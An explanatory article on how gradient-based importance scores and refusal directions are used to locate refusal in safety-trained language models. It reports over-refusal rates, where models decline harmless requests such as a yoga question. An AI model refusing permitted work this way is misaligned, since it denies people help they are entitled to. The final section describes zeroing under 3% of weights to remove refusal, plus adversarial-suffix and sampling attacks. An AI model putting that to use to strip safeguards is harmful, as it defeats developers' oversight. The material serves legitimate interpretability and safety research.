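# What gradients reveal about refusal in safety-trained language models

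## What is a gradient, and what could it say about refusal?

Safety-trained language models decline some requests, a behaviour researchers call refusal. For example, a chat model will usually say it cannot help a user commit a crime. Developers train the model to refuse late in training, by adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up. Nobody can tell which of these numbers cause refusal just by looking at them.

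Gradients are one way to investigate refusal. A gradient measures how fast some quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, changes when one of the model's numbers changes slightly. Training already uses gradients, so the tools for computing them are mature and need fairly little compute. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly work on models whose parameters anyone can download.

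### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software generates an answer by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, appending it to the sequence and running the model again.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a design made of a few dozen similar layers in a row. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the layers as communicating through a residual stream. This is a running vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and there is one at every token position. It starts out as a vector that represents the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice:

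h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the text so far, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Some recent models, known as mixtures of experts, have many MLP blocks side by side and send each token through only a few of them. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

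Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks added. (This ignores a rescaling step between blocks, which Barez and colleagues also leave out for simplicity.) Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one block contributed to a refusal.

Parameters and activations are often confused. Parameters, or weights, are mostly the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and request. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion parameters. Activations, including those in the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

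### How developers train refusal

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Models learn to refuse in later stages of training.

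Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of them. Developers collect requests paired with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. If some of the requests are harmful and their answers are polite refusals, the model also learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

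Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. The model learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, so it also learns what to avoid. The choice of refusals used in training matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people were improbable under the model being trained, and that training it towards them raised its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. Refusals the model had generated itself did not have these side effects.

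In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences to score answers. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model's parameters towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. Meta trained *Llama 2* (2023), an early open chat model, with supervised fine-tuning on adversarial prompts and safe answers, then with RLHF using a reward model devoted to safety.

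Some developers have since changed what they reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A curt refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it earns little reward, and the training favours partial answers or refusals that offer useful alternatives. The responses of a model trained this way no longer divide cleanly into refusals and non-refusals.

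The three methods produce different results even on the same starting model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. On one set of harmful prompts, the base model gave a harmful answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after a form of preference training. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 6.0% to 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and to 34.4% after preference training. The difference between the two trained versions is not due to method alone, because preference training needs pairs of responses and so used a different mixture of prompts.

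Released models show the same tension. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful English prompts but refused 31.8% of matched harmless ones across 60 languages. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT refused only 3.2% of the harmless prompts but answered 6.5% of the harmful ones. Some of the "harmless" prompts are debatable, since human raters agreed with that label only 65% of the time. Still, researchers looking for refusal inside a model should expect to find some mechanism that reacts to how a request sounds.

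### Loss, gradient and small nudges

All of these methods need a single number that measures how badly the model is doing. That number is the loss, and training tries to lower it. In supervised fine-tuning the loss on one example is

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + log p(y₃) + …]

where p(y₁) is the probability the model gives to the first token of the target answer, p(y₂) the probability it gives to the second token once the first is in place, and so on. Suppose the target is a three-token refusal and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is then 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. A model certain of every token would have a loss of zero.

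The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the model would take eight billion runs for an 8B model. This efficiency makes gradients attractive for measurement. Any quantity that depends smoothly on the model's numbers has a gradient, not only the loss.

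For a small enough nudge, the slope is all one needs:

change in output ≈ gradient × change in parameter

When several parameters change at once, the estimated change in the output is the sum of each parameter's change times its partial derivative. Mathematicians call this the first-order approximation because it treats a curve as the straight line that touches it at the current point.

A toy model shows both how well this works and how it goes wrong. Let the probability of refusing depend on two weights, w₁ and w₂:

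p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

Here h₁ is an activation that is 2 when a request looks harmful and 0 when it does not, and h₂ is always 1. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, w₁ pushes towards refusal on harmful requests and w₂ pushes towards answering everything. On a harmful request s = 2 − 1 = 1, and the model refuses with probability p = 0.731. The slope of p is p(1 − p)h₁ = 0.393 with respect to w₁ and p(1 − p)h₂ = 0.197 with respect to w₂. For this request, a small change in w₁ therefore changes p about twice as much as an equal change in w₂.

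| Change in w₁ | Refusal probability from the gradient | Actual refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| −0.1 | 0.692 | 0.690 |
| −1 | 0.338 | 0.269 |
| −2 | −0.055 | 0.047 |
| +1 | 1.124 | 0.953 |

The estimate is excellent for nudges of a tenth of a unit or less. It is off by seven percentage points for a full unit downwards and by seventeen for a full unit upwards, where it gives a probability above one. For two units downwards, it gives a probability below zero. These impossible values arise because the straight line continues where the curve flattens out.

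The flattening causes a worse problem in the other direction. Suppose training had gone further and w₁ were 3. The model would refuse this request with probability 0.993, and the slope with respect to w₁ would be only 0.013. Judging by that slope, setting w₁ to 0 would lower the refusal probability by about four percentage points, but it actually lowers it to 0.269. The refusal depends heavily on this weight, yet the gradient is close to zero because the refusal probability is already so close to 1.

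Differentiating a different quantity partly solves this problem. At the same point, with w₁ = 3, the loss on the answer "refuse" has a slope of −0.013 with respect to w₁, while the loss on "comply" has a slope of 1.99, about 150 times larger in size, for the same model and request. What a gradient shows about refusal therefore depends on which quantity researchers differentiate, and two groups that choose differently may well rank the same parameters differently.

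The choice is harder in a real model, where refusal is a property of a whole answer and has no single computable probability. Researchers have to pick a stand-in, such as the loss on a fixed refusal sentence. The stand-in will be misleading when a model declines in other words, or apologizes and then helps anyway.

### Three questions a gradient can answer

A gradient can show which parameters refusal is currently sensitive to. To compute it, we choose a set of requests and a measure of refusal, then differentiate the measure with respect to the parameters, as in the toy calculation. The result depends on the requests as much as on the model. In the toy calculation, h₁ is 0 on a harmless request, so the slope with respect to w₁ is exactly zero. Researchers therefore usually average over many requests, and must then decide how to turn billions of slopes into a ranking.

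A different calculation measures how much each activation affects refusal on a given request. It holds the parameters fixed and nudges an activation instead. In the toy model, the slope of p with respect to h₁ is p(1 − p)w₁ = 0.197, and with respect to h₂ it is −0.197. The same small increase in either activation would therefore change p by about the same amount but in opposite directions, even though the corresponding weights had unequal slopes.

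Nguyen and colleagues first used gradients to estimate how much each attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention block) would affect refusal if its activation on a harmful prompt were replaced with its activation on a harmless one. They kept the five heads with the largest estimates, then made the replacement in those heads and in the MLP blocks and measured the effect. This two-step approach is sensible because first-order estimates can be inaccurate for large changes, and swapping activations between two prompts often makes a large change.

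Training lowers the loss by moving each parameter a short step against its slope. For the toy model at its original setting, the loss on "refuse" is 0.313, with slopes of −0.538 for w₁ and −0.269 for w₂. A step of one tenth of the slope takes w₁ to 1.054 and w₂ to −0.973, which raises the refusal probability from 0.731 to 0.757. Both weights have moved towards refusal, and the change in w₂ will also make the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so ordinary training steps like this one can produce over-refusal.

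The training push and present sensitivity are easy to confuse because both are parameter gradients, but a finished model's gradient doesn't show how training changed it. Once training has succeeded, the push towards refusal on familiar requests is nearly zero, for the same reason that the slope at w₁ = 3 was tiny. Seeing what pushed the model during training requires copies saved along the way, or at least the model from before that training.

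### What "where" can mean

People who study these models often ask where safety training lives, and the word "where" covers at least three things.

The location of refusal can mean where safety training changed the weights. Finding this requires no gradient: one subtracts the base model's parameters from those of the safety-trained model and looks for the largest differences. It can also mean where behaviour is sensitive to changes in the weights, which parameter gradients measure. Or it can mean a part of the model that, when switched on, is enough to make an otherwise willing model refuse.

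A small addition to the toy model distinguishes these. Let h₁ = u × x, where u is an earlier weight and x is 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Pretraining has set u to 1, because distinguishing harmful from harmless text helps predict text in general. Before safety training w₁ is 0, so h₁ differs between harmful and harmless requests but has no effect on the output. Safety training then moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else.

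Subtraction, sensitivity and sufficiency give different answers about where safety is located, and all three are correct. By subtraction, it is entirely in w₁. By sensitivity, it is equally in u and w₁, since both now have a slope of 0.393. The slope for u was zero before safety training, so u has become important without changing. For sufficiency, adding 4 to the activation h₁ is enough to raise this model's probability of refusing a harmless request from 0.269 to 0.953, without changing any weight.

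Something like this may well be true of real models. Nguyen and colleagues found that exchanging activations at the first layer had a positive effect on refusal in all but one of their trained models. They take this as a sign that the concept of harmfulness dates from pretraining. The evidence is weak, because an exchange that early also changes what every later layer receives. They also cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who found that safety fine-tuning changes MLP weights only minimally. A small change in the weights could still change behaviour a lot if most of the machinery was already there.

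Even a correct location may be of limited use. Barez and colleagues point out that identifying a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it affects a behaviour does not automatically give reliable control over that behaviour.

### The refusal direction

The best-known answer to the sufficiency question predates most of the gradient work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Without using gradients, they computed each model's average residual-stream activations on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The resulting vector defines a direction in activation space. Erasing the activations' component along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector to the activations made them refuse harmless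 ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The team concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradients to search for directions that pass the same two tests, and found many rather than a single one. Every model they examined had cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. (A cone here is the set of all vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones.) They also found that two directions at right angles to each other can still interact, because erasing one in the early layers weakens the other in later layers. Under a stricter test that rules out such interactions, several independent directions remained, though each new one had less effect than the last.

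In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction was enough to switch safety refusals on or off in two small models, and that adding more directions to the intervention gained little. This does not contradict Wollschläger and colleagues, who asked how many different directions work, while Wang and colleagues asked how many are needed at a time. Wang and colleagues also report that distinct directions gave comparable control. However, even five directions together failed to capture refusals that had nothing to do with safety, such as those of a model instructed to refuse everything.

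It is only partly clear what the extra directions do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed a good deal, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). Yet pushing a model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

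Another split, earlier in the process, is between detecting harm and refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, in the tokens that follow it. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In the toy model, this means h₁ is high but w₁ does not turn it into a refusal. A method that measures only one of them will miss a fault in the other.

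## How is a gradient turned into a score for each parameter?

One backward pass through a model with eight billion parameters gives eight billion slopes. To rank the parameters, researchers turn each slope into an importance score, a number meant to reflect how much a behaviour such as refusal depends on that parameter. They use several formulas, which can rank the same parameters quite differently.

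Most scores start from the first-order approximation, in which the change in the loss is roughly the slope times the change in the parameter. Backpropagation gives the slope, but no parameter has been changed yet, so whoever designs the score has to assume a change.

### Gradient magnitude, SNIP and Expected Safety Impact

The simplest score is gradient magnitude:

|∂L/∂θ|

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss and ∂L/∂θ is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a parameter scores highly whether increasing it raises the loss or lowers it. Ranking parameters by this score compares the effects of changing each one by the same small amount. That is a little odd for a language model, whose weights differ greatly in size. A change of 0.01 would double a weight of 0.01 but hardly affect a weight of 2.

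SNIP, short for single-shot network pruning, replaces the equal change with deletion. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to remove most of the connections in small image classifiers before training them. They imagined a switch c on every weight, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so that the network computes with c × θ instead of θ. Testing every switch separately would be too slow, so they let the switches take values between 0 and 1 and used backpropagation to compute the slope of the loss with respect to each one. By the chain rule, that slope is the weight times its ordinary gradient, so the score is

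|θ · ∂L/∂θ|

The formula is a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when a weight is set to zero. It is older than SNIP, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) points out. Lee and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of the scores over all weights, which doesn't affect the ranking.

In the toy model of the previous section, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the SNIP scores for the refusal probability are 0.393 and 0.197. Setting each weight to zero in turn changes the probability by 0.462 and 0.150. The scores only roughly estimate these changes, but they rank the two weights correctly. They don't show that zeroing w₁ makes refusal less likely while zeroing w₂ makes it more likely.

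A weight of exactly zero has a SNIP score of zero, however steep its slope. Before safety training, w₁ in the toy model was 0 and had a slope of 0.393. SNIP correctly gives it no importance, since deleting it would change nothing. Its high gradient-magnitude score is also informative, because this is the weight that safety training then changed.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, brought SNIP to refusal by computing the loss on refusals of harmful requests. They take the absolute value for each request and only then average over requests. The order matters. If a weight has a slope of +1 on one refusal and −1 on another, averaging first gives zero, while taking absolute values first gives 1. (Squaring the slopes before averaging would also prevent cancellation, and gives a quantity related to Fisher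 information, which comes up later in connection with fine-tuning.)

The third imagined change is statistical. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, object that weights in different parts of a model vary on different scales, and that neither equal changes nor changes proportional to a weight's size reflect this. They start from S, the average safety rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, and write its change as a sum over parameters:

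ΔS ≈ Σ (∂S/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ

They then use a standard deviation, σ(θᵢ), as the typical size of Δθᵢ. The result is what they call Expected Safety Impact:

|σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

Qi and colleagues compute σ from one saved copy of the model, in which each weight has a single value, so σ must be the standard deviation of a group of weights. They do not specify the group. If it is a whole weight matrix, every weight in the matrix has the same σ, so the ranking within the matrix is identical to the ranking by the magnitude of ∂S/∂θ. Multiplying by σ then only affects how weights in different matrices compare. If the group is the entire model, σ has no effect on the ranking.

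Expected Safety Impact also relies on the assumption that σ predicts how far a weight will move. Qi and colleagues describe σ as an estimate of the variation to expect during fine-tuning, but weights can be widely spread within a matrix and still hardly move during further training. In their tests, Expected Safety Impact found more influential weights than SNIP or gradient magnitude did. Those comparisons changed both the multiplier and the quantity differentiated, so they don't show how much σ contributed.

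### A worked example

This example compares two weights from different matrices and, for simplicity, uses each weight's same gradient in all three formulas. Weight A is tiny and has a steep gradient, while weight B is large and has a shallow one.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.01 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 5 | 0.1 | |
| σ | 0.05 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient magnitude | 5 | 0.1 | A |
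| SNIP | 0.05 | 0.2 | B |
| Expected Safety Impact | 0.25 | 0.05 | A |

The slope of A is 50 times that of B, so A ranks first unless the hypothetical change in B is more than 50 times the change in A. Gradient magnitude uses equal changes, and Expected Safety Impact uses a change 10 times larger for B, so both rank A first. SNIP uses the change that would delete each weight, which is 200 times larger for B, so it ranks B first.

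All of these rankings are valid, because a ranking depends on which change to the parameters is being considered. Deleting B would have a larger effect than deleting A (to first order), but changing both by the same small amount would have a larger effect through A. The score should therefore suit the question. SNIP is a natural choice for studying how pruning would affect refusal. It is less suitable for studying the risks of further training, which usually changes weights slightly without deleting them.

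### Integrated gradients

All three scores use the slope at a single point, so they can be misleading where the function has flattened out. This problem is called saturation, and a later section covers it in detail. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

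Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual value x, and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output of interest, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the variables add up to the difference between the output at x and at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

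Integrated gradients was designed for inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but the same formula works for weights. In the toy model with w₁ = 3, the SNIP score is only 0.04, while integrating the gradient from w₁ = 0 to w₁ = 3 with the other weight fixed gives 0.724, the true drop in refusal probability when w₁ is set to zero. With a baseline of zero, SNIP amounts to integrated gradients using the slope at the end of the path instead of the average slope.

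The extra accuracy takes more computation, because software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at several points, each of which needs its own backward pass. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), an audit of importance scores, uses 16 points and a zero baseline. It scores whole rows of weight matrices, where a row is the set of weights that produce one output number of a layer.

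When several variables move together, the scores also depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. An alternative method from economics averages over the orders in which the two could change and gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

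### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, splitting it among the numbers that contributed. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer must add up to the original score, a rule called conservation. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, a common rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

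Rᵢ = R × (aᵢwᵢ) / (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …)

R is the relevance of the layer's output, and aᵢ is an input with weight wᵢ. Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −1, so the output is 3, and its relevance is 6. The inputs then receive 8 and −2, which add up to 6. If the contributions were 4 and −3.9, the denominator would be only 0.1 and the shares would be very large, so in practice the formula usually includes a small constant in the denominator.

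LRP differs most clearly from ordinary gradients at nonlinear functions. Backpropagation multiplies by the function's slope, so the gradient becomes zero where the function is flat, while a standard LRP rule passes the relevance through unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* also notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the MLP blocks, so those versions couldn't be used to score MLP weights.

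LRP takes about as much compute as a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses it as the input times a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass with altered rules at the nonlinear functions, attention and normalization. The backward pass can also stop at an internal part of the model, as in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to score attention heads. Eswar and colleagues use LRP to score rows of weights. Unlike SNIP scores, their LRP scores have a sign, so they can separate rows that push towards refusal from rows that push towards compliance.

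Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores if their internal steps differ. This objection is serious if the goal is to explain only a network's external behavior, but it seems weaker here because anyone looking for refusal inside a model cares about the internal steps. Still, LRP's splitting rule is a choice, as is the path in integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, concludes that no such method is free of assumptions. It cites earlier work in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

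### Wanda, a comparison without gradients

A much cheaper score uses no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, whose name stands for "weights and activations". For the weight that connects input j to output i of a layer, the score is

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across a sample of text (the square root of the sum of its squares). In large language models a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, so judging weights by size alone can be badly wrong. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes 5 to the output, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes only 1. Wanda ranks the smaller weight first, and a single forward pass is enough to compute it.

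Wanda is based on the assumption that a weight matters if deleting it changes the immediate output of its layer. The formula doesn't account for whether that output affects refusal. Refusal influences the scores only through the choice of text, so Wei and colleagues measure activations only on the tokens of the refusals, not on those of the prompts.

Wanda is closer to SNIP than it looks. At a single token position, the gradient for a weight is the input it multiplies times the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The SNIP score is therefore

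|Wᵢⱼ| · |Xⱼ| · |∂L/∂yᵢ|

with yᵢ for the output. The first two factors are the Wanda score. All weights in one row share the same last factor, so at a single position the two scores rank the weights within a row identically (unless the slope is zero). Differences appear when one compares weights in different rows or combines many positions, because some outputs and some tokens matter more to the loss than others. Later pruning scores, including one proposed in *Wanda++* (2025), add gradient information back in.

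Sun and colleagues compare weights only within a row, which worked better for pruning language models than comparing them across a layer. Wei and colleagues do the same for refusal. Every row then gets the same share of top-ranked weights, so this ranking alone cannot show that refusal depends more on one layer than on another. Qi and colleagues rank all the weights in the model together, which allows that comparison but makes the result more sensitive to differences in scale between layers.

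### Which quantity to differentiate

Every gradient-based score also needs a measurable stand-in for refusal. Wei and colleagues use the loss on a written refusal. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions and collected its refusals, then computed how improbable each refusal was under the model. This is easy to do, but most tokens in a refusal have little to do with refusing, so the gradient of the full loss also reflects weights that help the model spell words and finish sentences. Wei and colleagues therefore made a second version that includes only the opening words, such as "I am sorry". This version is more focused but depends more on one wording.

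Eswar and colleagues compare two kinds of opening instead. From the model's scores for the first token of its answer, they take those of tokens that begin refusals, such as the first token of "Unfortunately", and subtract those of tokens that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure". The difference is called a margin:

m = (score of refusing tokens) − (score of complying tokens)

Each group covers up to 40 phrases, so their scores have to be combined. The paper's main text uses the highest score in each group, while its algorithm uses the average. The two methods can give margins with opposite signs. For example, if the refusing scores are 6 and 0 and the complying scores are both 4, the margin is 2 using the highest scores and −1 using the averages. Only one token in each group affects the gradient when the highest scores are used.

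The advantage of a margin is that it doesn't flatten out as a probability does. If the toy model's s is the margin, the slope of s with respect to w₁ is h₁ = 2 whether w₁ is 1 or 3. The disadvantage is that the margin depends on a single token of the response. A model can begin with "Sure" and then decline, and "I" could begin either "I must decline" or "I can help".

Qi and colleagues have a second model, called a judge, rate the whole answer. Their main judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. An answer's safety rating is the probability that the judge assigns to "safe", and S is the average rating over many harmful requests. This method works for refusals in any wording, not just fixed ones, and for models that have had no safety training. Using a different judge, GPTFuzz, changed their results by less than three percentage points on every model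 they tested.

However, a safe answer is not necessarily a refusal. A model may get a high safety rating for answering a dangerous question with general safety advice or harmless nonsense. The rating therefore measures refusal only indirectly, though it may be closer to what the developers wanted from models trained to give safe partial answers.

### How gradients pass through sampled text

The judge's rating doesn't provide a useful slope. When a weight changes slightly, each sampled token either stays the same or switches to another, so the rating either stays constant or jumps. Qi and colleagues get around this with Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces each sampled token with a mixture of tokens that changes smoothly with the weights.

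1. The model computes its token scores as usual. Suppose there are only two tokens, "Sorry" with 1.5 and "Sure" with 1.2.

2. Software adds random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each score. With this kind of noise, picking the highest noisy score is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. If the noise is 0.4 for "Sorry" and −0.3 for "Sure", the noisy scores are 1.9 and 0.9, and ordinary sampling would pick "Sorry".

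3. Instead of picking, the software converts the noisy scores into proportions with a softmax, the function that also turns a model's scores into probabilities:

   ỹ = softmax((l + g) / τ)

Here l stands for the scores, g for the noise and τ for a setting called temperature. At τ = 1 the mixture is 73% "Sorry" and 27% "Sure". At τ = 0.5 it is 88% and 12%, and at τ = 0.1 it is more than 99.99% "Sorry".

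4. The model and the judge may have different vocabularies. A matrix of ones and zeros, M, matches each token of the model to the judge's token with exactly the same text. Tokens without an exact match drop out.

5. The judge processes the mixtures as if they were text and returns a probability of "safe". Every step is now smooth, so backpropagation can run from the rating through the judge, the matrix M and the mixtures to the weights of the original model:

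   ∂S/∂θ ≈ average of (∂P/∂ỹ) · M · (∂ỹ/∂θ)

   where P is the judge's probability of "safe".

The noise stays fixed during the backward pass, so the slope describes how the same random draw would change if the weights were slightly different. Choosing the temperature involves a trade-off. At τ = 1, the share of "Sorry" has a slope of about 0.20 with respect to its score, but the judge receives a blend of two words, unlike anything in its training. At τ = 0.1, the mixture is almost ordinary text, but the slope is only about 0.0005. Qi and colleagues favour low temperatures because the mixture stays close to the actual tokens. The resulting gradient is still an approximation, and the score adds a first-order approximation of its own.

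### Subtracting what ordinary tasks need

A weight can score highly on refusals without being specific to refusing. Wei and colleagues point out that, to decline a request for steps to commit fraud, a model must understand that the user wants a list of steps, then recognize that fraud is illegal, and finally write a coherent reply. Weights that help with any of these tasks can score highly.

One solution is to compute the same score on harmless requests and subtract it. In the toy model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the slopes of the refusal probability on a harmful request are 0.393 for w₁ and 0.197 for w₂. On a harmless request they are 0 and 0.197. Subtracting leaves 0.393 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, which is right in that only w₁ responds to harm.

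Eswar and colleagues do this with 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that match as closely as possible. Since their aim was to make models refuse more, they scored how strongly each row pushes towards compliance. They converted these scores into ranks between 0 and 1 within each layer, subtracted the harmless rank from the harmful one, and deducted a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary text:

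final score = (rank on harmful − rank on harmless) − λ × (rank on ordinary text)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for a high rank on ordinary text. A row ranked 0.90 on harmful requests and 0.85 on harmless ones scores 0.05 before the penalty, while a row ranked 0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.6. If the second row is ranked 0.8 on ordinary text and λ is 0.5, its final score is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The harmful and harmless requests need to match, because if the harmful ones were all about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, the subtraction would also pick out rows that deal with chemistry.

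Wei and colleagues subtract sets of weights instead of scores. They rank the weights once using refusals and again using general instructions and answers with safety-related material filtered out. They then take the top q% of weights for safety and remove any that are also in the top p% for general usefulness, or utility. For example, if a row of 1,000 weights has 50 in the top safety set, 100 in the top utility set and 35 in both, 15 safety weights remain. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies the same subtraction to Wanda scores, and *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) also separates safety regions from utility regions before comparing them.

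The size of the remaining set depends heavily on p and q, and there is no principled way to choose them. Wei and colleagues searched over values from 0.1 to 90. A cutoff also treats weights just inside and just outside the utility set very differently, although their scores may be almost the same.

A more serious problem is that removing shared weights changes what the method measures. In the extended toy model, refusal is as sensitive to the pretrained weight u as to w₁, but u also helps predict text in general and may well rank high for utility. Subtraction would then remove u and keep only w₁. The remaining weights matter for refusal and relatively little else, and they may be a small part of what the model needs in order to refuse.

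## How much of the model does refusal depend on, and where?

Damaging a small share of a model's weights is often enough to make it stop refusing. Estimates of that share range from about 0.1% to 3%, depending on how researchers choose and alter the weights. Refusal may also depend on the rest of the model, because a behaviour that needs many parts can fail when only one small part is damaged.

### An early estimate of less than 3%

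Wei and colleagues studied two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They zeroed the weights that scored high on refusals but not on general usefulness. Then they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised attack success in ordinary use from zero to over 90%. Attack success was close to 100% under two kinds of attack, one that adds strings of tokens designed to defeat refusal and one that samples five answers and succeeds if any of them is harmful. When less than 1% of the weights were removed, attack success in ordinary use was typically under 30%, but both attacks worked nearly every time.

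General ability suffered less. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests offer two answers per question and the others usually offer four. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

A second method did less damage to the model's other abilities. One can write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which affects the layer's output along a single direction. The matrices here have up to 4,096 such pieces. Removing fewer than 100 of them, about 2.5%, also broke refusal, provided those pieces mattered for refusals and not for ordinary answers. One such removal raised attack success in ordinary use to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

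The method has to exclude weights that the model needs for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The refusals disappeared too, but this is weak evidence about refusal because the team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include gibberish.

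Wei and colleagues chose to cap the removals they compared at 3%, so that figure is an upper limit on the damage needed, not the measured size of a region.

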